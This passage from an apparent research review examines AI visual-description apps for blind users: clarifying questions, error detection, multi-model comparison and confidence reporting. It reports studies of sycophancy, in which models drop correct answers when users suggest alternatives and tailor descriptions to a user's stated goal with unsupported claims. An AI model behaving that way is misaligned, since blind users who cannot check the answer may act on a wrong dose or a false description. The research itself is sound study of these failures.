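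All four sources received the goal, so the study doesn't show how much knowing it improved the instructions. Nobody walked anywhere either.

In about a fifth of the examples, the model had to reason about something the photo might not show, such as where a remote could be. Sighted raters found the text-only GPT-4's instructions more useful for these examples (5.00) than for the easier ones (4.39). The prompt instructed the model to say when it couldn't see the object and then suggest where it might be. A guess presented this way gives the user somewhere to search without misleading her about what is in view.

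In interviews, participants criticised references to things they couldn't see, such as "near the big sign". They disliked being told to walk an exact number of feet, because the system couldn't tell them when they had walked that far. An instruction like "Walk until you reach the corner" gives blind people an endpoint they can detect themselves. One participant found some of the instructions wordy or condescending.

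### When the goal influences the answer

*SceneScout* (Jain, Findlater and Gleason, 2025) tailors descriptions to a user's stated goals before a trip. The prototype, developed at Apple, uses GPT-4o to describe street-level photos from Apple Maps. In one mode, it describes a chosen route in stretches of 30 to 40 metres. In the other, the user enters a purpose, such as finding a quiet area to live in, and keywords such as "parks", then explores freely. At each junction, the system describes every direction and suggests the one that best fits the user's purpose.

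Ten people tried it, nine of them totally blind and one with low vision. All worked for a large technology company and were probably more familiar with AI than most blind people. They rated the descriptions' relevance at 4.4 out of 5 for free exploration and 3.9 for route previews, which need more precision. For example, one participant wanted to know whether a corner had two dropped kerbs at right angles or a single one at 45 degrees, because he couldn't work out which way to face from "there are curb cuts".

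The team checked more than 550 sentences against the photos and map data. They rated 72% correct, 14% partly correct and 8% wrong, and couldn't verify the other 6%. The most common errors were plausible details that weren't there, such as pedestrian signals at a crossing without any. Left-right mistakes and invented objects each made up 16% of the errors. A blind person at home can't check for these errors unless she already knows the street.

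Of the descriptions written for free exploration, 61% were fully relevant to the user's purpose and another 35% were partly relevant. But subjective words such as "quiet" and "well-maintained" were also more common in this mode, mainly in attempts to address that purpose. After hearing one street described this way, a participant asked, "How does it know that it's a quiet residential area?" A photo can show houses and few cars at one moment, but not how noisy the street is at night.

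This resembles the sycophancy that Islam and colleagues measured. Once the user says she wants a quiet street, the easiest relevant description is that the street is quiet. An app could avoid this by selecting facts relevant to her purpose and letting her draw the conclusion, for example by reporting houses, parked cars and no visible shops. Participants asked for this kind of objectivity, and one objected to advice about being careful on the pavement: "Don't tell me what I should do. Tell me the information."

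Because participants were planning trips, they had time to read. For walking, they suggested even shorter "mini" descriptions that cover only landmarks and pavement conditions, with longer ones available when they stopped. Jain and colleagues haven't tested whether the descriptions help people once they set off.

### Teaching models when to ask

An app that can't predict the user's purpose can ask, but current models rarely do so by themselves. Jang and Kim argue that a model should ask only when an ambiguous question could refer to too many objects to list, which in their examples means at least five. If one object stands out, the model should assume that the user means it. If two or three do, it should answer for each.

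People don't always agree on which response a question needs. When three people chose a response to each of 200 questions, the majority matched Jang and Kim's rule for 98 of the 100 questions with an obvious answer, but for only 32 of the 50 where the rule was to list the possibilities and 32 of the 50 where it was to ask.

The rule for deciding what stands out may also suit sighted photographers better than blind ones. It gives higher scores to objects that are larger and closer to the centre of the picture. More than half of the VizWiz photos have framing problems, so the object a blind user meant to photograph may be small, cut off or near the edge.

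When the researchers explained the options to GPT-5, it still asked for clarification on only 4.78% of the questions that called for it. A much smaller model that they trained on these choices asked on 86.33%. In a follow-up test, GPT-5 supplied one clarifying hint for each of 100 questions, and even with the hints, two trained models answered 20% and 27% of them incorrectly. The test didn't include the same questions without hints, so it doesn't measure how much asking helped.

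Jian and colleagues compared answering ambiguous questions directly with asking for clarification first. They trained LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, to ask up to three questions, with GPT-4 playing a user who could answer only yes or no. On a 100-point accuracy score, the larger version got 31.61 when it answered directly and 37.92 when it could ask first. On 400 ambiguous questions written by people, the score rose from 35.25 to 39.67.

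The wording of a clarifying question matters too. GPT-4o often asked vague questions, such as which part of the image the user meant, but a blind user may not know what parts there are. The trained model suggested a specific meaning that the user could accept or reject, such as asking whether the user wanted to know which major city a woman in the photo was probably sitting in.

A model that asks more often will also ask when it doesn't need to. The trained model asked about 54% of the ambiguous questions, and 94% of the questions it queried were in fact ambiguous. That sounds accurate, but half of the test questions were ambiguous. Chen and colleagues found that under 4% were in two ordinary collections. At that rate, for every 100 questions,

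- needed clarifications = 4 × 0.54 ≈ 2
- needless clarifications = 96 × 0.035 ≈ 3,

where 0.035 is the share of clear questions that the model would query, calculated from the test results. More than half of its clarifying questions would then waste the user's time. The real balance could be better, since the 4% covers only uncertainty about which object the user means and leaves out uncertainty about her purpose.

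Riedler and colleagues tried to reduce needless questions without retraining the model. They recorded its internal numbers when it asked or listed possibilities and when it settled on one interpretation, and calculated the average difference, *v*. While the model writes an answer, their software changes its internal numbers from *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + *α* × *v*.

A positive *α* makes the model more likely to ask or list, and a negative one less likely. Adding this adjustment to written instructions raised the share of ambiguous questions that one model asked about from 44% to 92%. But the models also asked about clear questions, and on average handled only 59.0% of inputs properly. A model that never asked would have scored 50%, because half of the questions were clear.

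The team therefore added a classifier that predicts whether a question is ambiguous and makes *α* positive or negative accordingly. This raised the average to 77.0%. The classifier was right 93.8% of the time on one set of questions and 77.2% on the other, so deciding when to ask is still a large part of the problem.

Sometimes the picture and the question are both clear, but the answer depends on a fact outside them. *Clarify or Answer* (Cao, Wen and Wang, 2026) gives the example of asking whether a photo was taken in the first or second half of the year. The season may be visible, but the answer also depends on the hemisphere. A blind user's purpose is often this kind of missing fact. Someone who asks whether there is a chair hasn't said whether she wants to sit on it or avoid it.

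Their system uses one model to decide whether to ask a clarifying question and another to write it, because the two skills need different training examples. Across three datasets, including one based on VizWiz, the first question produced most of the improvement and further questions added little, which is encouraging for people on the move. But that one question could still be long, because the training rewards any clarifying question under 50 words, and a 49-word question takes almost 20 seconds to hear at 150 words a minute.

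None of this research timed a conversation with a blind person. In the tests that went beyond the clarifying question, a language model supplied the reply or the hint, so those tests left out difficulties a blind person might face, such as having to stop walking, missing the sound of traffic or repeating an answer that a speech recogniser misheard.

### The cost of an extra turn

A worked example gives an idea of the cost. Suppose the traveller enters the hotel lobby and asks "What is in front of me?" because she wants the lift. The app could respond in several ways:

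- It could describe everything: "You are in a bright hotel lobby with a marble floor and a high ceiling. Straight ahead is a reception desk with two people behind it. On the left are four armchairs, a low glass table and a large plant. The lift is on the right, past the desk."
- It could guess correctly and begin with "The lift is on the right, past the desk."
- It could guess wrongly: "The reception desk is straight ahead, about six metres away, with nobody waiting." She would then have to ask, "Where is the lift?"
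- It could ask, "Are you looking for reception, the lift or a seat?" She would reply, "The lift."
- It could list the likeliest possibilities: "Reception is straight ahead, the lift is on the right past the desk, and there are seats on the left."

The table assumes that she and the app both speak at 150 words a minute and that the app takes four seconds to prepare each reply, about as long as WanderGuide took for a concise description.

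| Response | Words she hears before the part about the lift | Time until that part begins |
|---|---|---|
| Long description | 40 | 20.0 seconds |
| Correct guess | 0 | 4.0 seconds |
| Wrong guess | 13 | 14.8 seconds |
| Clarifying question | 10 | 12.8 seconds |
| Short list | 4 | 5.6 seconds |

With the clarifying question, she hears 30 fewer words than with the long description but saves only about seven seconds, because she has to wait for the app twice. If she listens at double speed, she hears about the lift after 12 seconds with the long description and 10.8 seconds with the clarifying question, so the saving shrinks to 1.2 seconds.

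If the guess is right with probability *p*, the average time is 4*p* + 14.8(1 − *p*) seconds. This is less than 12.8 seconds when *p* is above about 0.19, so if only time matters, the app should guess when it has more than a one-in-five chance of being right.

That calculation holds only if she notices a wrong guess. Here she will, because she wanted the lift and heard about the desk. But if she asks "What is the medicine?" with three bottles in view and hears the name of the wrong one, she has no reason to ask again. She could then take the wrong medicine, so a ten-word clarifying question is well worth the wait.

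Users would notice wrong guesses more easily if the app restated their goal before answering, as Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recommend in the VisionPal diary study. Starting an answer with "The bottle nearest your hand is..." adds a few words and lets users catch a mistake about which bottle they meant.

In the lobby, the short list is almost as quick as a correct guess and doesn't require predicting her exact purpose. It works because there are only three likely purposes and each can be covered in a few words. In a corridor with ten doors, the list would become another long description, and a question would be quicker.

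Asking has another disadvantage if the traveller keeps walking. At one metre per second, she would be almost nine metres from where the app took the picture by the time she finished saying "The lift". The app would need to take a new picture before answering, or it could send her towards a lift she had already passed.

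## How users check answers and recover from errors

Several blind or disabled people have learned to distrust AI with medicine labels, but some misreadings are much easier to spot than others. One tool gave the directions "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day" for a tube of skin medication, and the user knew at once that this was wrong. When VisionPal misread a 200-milligram dose as 100 milligrams, there was no such clue, because both doses are plausible and the packet feels the same either way.

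The tube example comes from *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), an American Foundation for the Blind survey of 1,735 American adults. Of these, 1,070 had a disability or health condition, including 368 who were blind or had low vision. Everyone surveyed already used AI at least occasionally, so the survey can't show how many disabled people use it. Of the disabled participants, 44% had used AI for visual descriptions, compared with 26% of the others.

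Mistakes in those descriptions had hurt people or made their lives harder, according to 91 disabled users (roughly 19% of those who used descriptions) and 15 users without disabilities (roughly 9%). One person would have made serious mistakes on a tax form without a human check.

Even so, disabled users were more likely than other users to call the descriptions "mostly accurate" (56.3% compared with 46.4%), but less likely to say this of captions of speech (50.5% compared with 58.5%). Silverman and colleagues suggest that disabled people detect errors in captions more easily than errors in descriptions. The evidence for this is indirect, since only about a third of the disabled participants were blind or had low vision.

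### What gives an error away

For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States about how they check AI descriptions. All but one were totally blind, which the team defined to include people who can perceive light. Everyone used Seeing AI, but only seven used Be My AI, so many of the examples come from apps that couldn't take follow-up questions.

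Participants caught some errors by touch. An app described one participant's packet as possibly an ice pop, but they recognized it as corn on the cob by feeling the cellophane and the shape underneath. Another participant could tell cans of beans, corn and tomatoes apart by shaking them. Smell could also help a user recognize that a bottle an app had called shampoo contained cleaning fluid.

Participants also caught errors by using what they already knew. Be My AI listed brands of tequila in a bar that one participant knew well, including some the bar didn't sell. Other errors, such as "dot corn" for "dot com" in a web address, were so familiar that participants corrected them without thinking.

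These checks fail when the wrong answer is as plausible as the right one. Seeing AI gave one participant October 1st as the deadline for some paperwork because it had misinterpreted "10/01", which meant January 10th.

Users can also doubt a true answer because it conflicts with common sense. When Be My AI described a vending machine in a school staff room, a teacher found this odd, having never come across one in a staff room. A colleague confirmed that it was there.

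### Checking against remaining sight

People with low vision can sometimes compare an app's output with what they see. In *NavSight in the Wild*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people with low vision a phone app that highlights kerbs, pavements, vehicles and other objects in the live camera view. The participants used it outdoors for a week, and all 12 noticed errors by making this comparison. One saw the app mark a drink bottle as a pole and miss a nearby bench.

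This check is much faster than feeling a packet or finding a colleague, and it works beyond arm's length. But it works least well when the user most needs help. After rain, one woman couldn't easily tell the kerb from the pavement, and the app also made more mistakes on wet ground. Another participant could easily check the app's outlines of obstacles, but only because he had seen the obstacles before the app marked them.

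Two participants reported that the app sometimes mistakenly coloured a step as part of the pavement, which hid the change in height. Because the highlighting moved with the live picture, they couldn't go back and check a moment they were unsure about, as they could with a photo.

Participants also tried to explain the errors. Two believed the app was more accurate when they selected fewer types of object, so they switched some off. To protect privacy, Wu and colleagues hadn't recorded the camera pictures, so they couldn't test this.

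### Taking another photo or asking again

A new photo gives the model new evidence and is most useful if the user changes something first, for example by turning the packet or moving away from a lamp. If the app reads the same dose from two angles, glare is less likely to have caused an error. The model may still misread the label in every photo or fail to recognise the object. Seeing AI described a picture of a Cambodian dancer on one participant's shirt as an animal, an error that better framing might not fix.

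In the Be My AI diaries, taking more photos usually helped when information was missing or unreadable. Those users knew they had a problem, but someone who hears a wrong but plausible dose has no reason to take another photo. Several participants in Alharbi and colleagues' study also couldn't tell whether the app or their own camera aim had caused an error.

Repeating the question without a new photo is much less useful. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested this on small open models with factual questions and no pictures. One model gave 81 wrong answers that it kept when asked once more. The results of trying to correct them were:

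- Asking repeatedly, up to the fifth turn, corrected two.
- Starting a new chat corrected none.
- Offering the model the option to abstain corrected none. It abstained on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of questions it had been answering correctly.
- Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

The repeated request included an instruction to keep the answer unless the model was sure it had been wrong, which probably discouraged changes. But asking in a new chat worked no better. Larger models that are given pictures may behave differently, although an answer that stays the same could still be wrong.

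Rewording the question is more likely to produce a different answer. Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, interviewed 14 blind people who used AI for help with computer problems. Eleven struggled to find the right wording, because small changes could lead to very different replies. If two replies conflict, the user knows that at least one is unreliable but still has to find out which.

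### Why an apology proves little

Users can also tell the app that it is wrong. One participant in *Misfitting With AI* asked Be My AI for the extension number of a work phone, then called the number it gave and reached the school counsellor. The app apologised when the participant pointed out the mistake, but the participant already knew from the call that the number was wrong.

Another participant asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photo was really a white cane. It was, but Be My AI continued to call it a hiking pole.

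The value of an apology depends on how often the model also backs down from correct answers. Suppose a share *f* of its answers are wrong. When the user proposes a different answer, the model gives in with probability *a* if it was wrong and *b* if it was right. Once it has given in, the probability that its original answer was wrong is

*f* × *a* / (*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *b*).

A rough illustration uses 26% for *f*, the share of VisionPal's answers that contained something false, and 80% for *a*, which is within the range Tran found when the user supplied the right answer. In the experiment by Islam and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up correct answers about 51% of the time. At that rate, an apology raises the probability of an error only from 26% to about 35%. At Grok 4.2's rate of about 11%, an apology raises it to 72%. A blind user is unlikely to know either figure for her app.

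*Pointing to a Llama and Call it a Camel* (2025) found that even gently worded opinions led every model tested to change more than 10% of its answers. Extra training made the models less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but also less likely to accept correct ones. Users may therefore find it harder to correct such a model when, for example, it misidentifies a white cane.

Users can avoid giving the model an answer to copy by challenging its answer without suggesting another. Tran found that saying "I think that's wrong" made models waver on correct answers and rarely led them to fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026), however, reports that such a challenge can help a model correct itself if it has room to reason before it answers.

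A model that reasons before answering can still adopt a wrong answer the user suggests. All the models Islam and colleagues tested reasoned first, and the suggestion often changed the reasoning itself. When the team restored a model's original reasoning on maths problems, the model returned to 79.2% of the correct answers it had abandoned. A blind user who doubts a phone number would therefore do better to ask for the digits one by one than to suggest the number she expects.

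### Comparing several descriptions

Consulting a second app can reveal a disagreement without settling it. When one participant in *Misfitting With AI* photographed a room, one app described a clock and another described a hat. The second app may also be unable to check the first app's answer. Someone who suspected that Be My AI had listed the buttons on a grill in the wrong order couldn't check with Seeing AI, because the buttons had symbols instead of text.

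Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, built a tool that makes it easier to compare descriptions of the same picture. It sends the picture to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each. Another model then merges the nine descriptions into one, which may say that a table has a top made of "marble or glass or wood". The tool also summarizes what the descriptions agree on, where they conflict and what only one of them mentions.

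Nine totally blind people and six with some light perception tried the tool. They examined nine difficult pictures, including ones of a medicine bottle, a map and a chart. Six pictures came from VizWiz and three from Reddit. For each picture, a participant received one description, the full list of nine descriptions, or the merged version with its summary. They had up to four minutes to point out anything that was wrong, speculative or merely an opinion.

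| Result | One description | List of nine | Merged version and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Wrong or speculative claims flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

With the merged version, participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims as with a single description. Their flagging was also more accurate, as the share of false alarms among the factual claims they flagged fell from about 22% to 12.5%.

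However, nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one does. Some of the flagged errors may not have appeared in the single description, so the 4.9 figure doesn't mean that users became that many times better at detecting errors in a given text. The study also used pictures chosen to cause disagreement, so lower trust was reasonable, but the results can't show whether the tool would also make people doubt accurate descriptions of easy pictures.

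Eleven of the 15 participants liked the summary best. Most found the full list too much to remember, since a screen reader reads it from beginning to end. Comparing descriptions can also reveal details that users can check themselves. One participant noticed that the models' descriptions differed on whether a bottle was square or round, which he could have checked by holding it.

### When models share a mistake

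Agreement among models is harder to interpret. One participant felt "pretty secure" about details that all the models mentioned, but a misleading photo can cause all of them to make the same error.

Suppose three models each get 20% of questions wrong and their errors are independent. All three are right on 51.2% of questions (0.8³) and all three are wrong on 0.8% (0.2³). When they agree, they are therefore wrong at most about 1.5% of the time.

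Now suppose that each model still answers 20% of questions wrong, but half of those errors come from pictures that mislead all three, such as a label on which glare makes an 8 look like a 3. All three then give the same wrong answer to 10% of questions and the correct answer to about 63%. When they agree, they are wrong almost 14% of the time.

Asking the same model three times gives even less protection, since its answers share the same weaknesses. When Chen and colleagues ran their study, Be My AI used GPT-4o, one of the models available through ChatGPT, so a user who compared the two apps could be asking the same model twice without realising it. The team doesn't report how often all the descriptions contained the same error.

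Disagreement between descriptions can also mislead users. One participant distrusted a correct detail about Romania on a map because only some of the descriptions mentioned it, though the others may have omitted it rather than contradicted it.

### Spoken statements of confidence

An app could warn users about doubtful answers by stating how confident it is. Participants in a study by Alharbi and colleagues had mixed opinions about this. One thought a rating such as 80% would help them decide when to ask a person to read a document instead. Another preferred words such as "less certain", attached to the doubtful part of the text. A third objected that the app had no correct version of the document to compare its reading with. Others didn't want to spend time listening to ratings.

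These were opinions about a feature the apps didn't yet offer. A rating has to be calibrated to be useful, meaning that about 80% of the answers rated 80% are right. In one of Tran's models, stated confidence fell as the conversation continued, even when accuracy stayed the same or improved. Meanwhile, a score calculated from the probabilities of the answer's words often rose. A user who heard one of these numbers could therefore trust an answer that she would doubt if she heard the other.

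The tool that compares descriptions can also report the percentage of descriptions that agree on a detail. If five of nine descriptions mention a marble table top, it reports 56%, but this isn't the probability that the table top is marble. Five participants preferred to hear which models supported a claim, four preferred percentages, two preferred words such as "well-supported", and four wanted no indication of support.

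People also judge an answer's reliability by its wording. One participant thought a chart description was very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", although it had serious factual errors. If an app removed such words to sound more fluent, its mistakes would become more convincing. A specific warning, such as "the last digit is blurred", would be more useful because the user would know what to doubt and how they might fix the problem.

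### What a sighted helper adds

Many of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed turned to someone they trusted when a mistake could be serious. For less important questions, they asked whoever was nearby. One participant sometimes checked the colour of a shirt with the driver on the way to university.

Asking a person to check an answer can expose private information. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 60% of blind and low-vision people who used AI descriptions preferred AI to a human reader for sensitive information if the tool didn't save or share the pictures. The figure fell to 16% if the tool shared them with a technology company.

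The recordings by Rudaz and colleagues show that a remote helper can do more than give a second opinion. When Laura searched her blanket with ChatGPT, she repeated the same cycle four times. ChatGPT described the view, and while it was speaking she moved the phone or cleared away clothes. She then asked about the new view and held the phone still for the answer.

While Laura was still searching for the stain, ChatGPT told her that the area looked clean and added, "I think you're good to go." The description may have been correct, since the stain could have been outside the picture, but the conclusion was premature.

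The Be My Eyes volunteer, whom the researchers call Morgan, couldn't see a stain at first either. When Laura's hand came into view, Morgan didn't wait for another question before telling her to feel around. Morgan then interrupted herself to ask Laura to wait and move back a little.

After they agreed on a starting point, Morgan guided Laura's hand to the stain and said "right there" as it arrived. Laura scratched the blanket and asked, "Yeah?" Morgan confirmed that there was a little spot. With this last exchange, they verified that Laura was feeling the same place Morgan could see.

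Rudaz and colleagues identify four things that Morgan did and ChatGPT didn't:

- She connected what she saw with what Laura could touch.
- She told Laura how to improve the camera's view.
- She used what Laura was feeling to guide the search.
- She changed her instructions in mid-sentence as the picture changed.

ChatGPT spoke only in reply, so it couldn't tell Laura to stop if the stain came into view as she moved the phone. Guided Vision's aiming instructions address one of these differences. Another assistant might also have handled the blanket better.

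Rudaz and colleagues question whether an AI assistant should take as much initiative as Morgan did. An assistant that interrupts is deciding what deserves the user's attention, and a blind person has fewer ways to check whether that decision is right.
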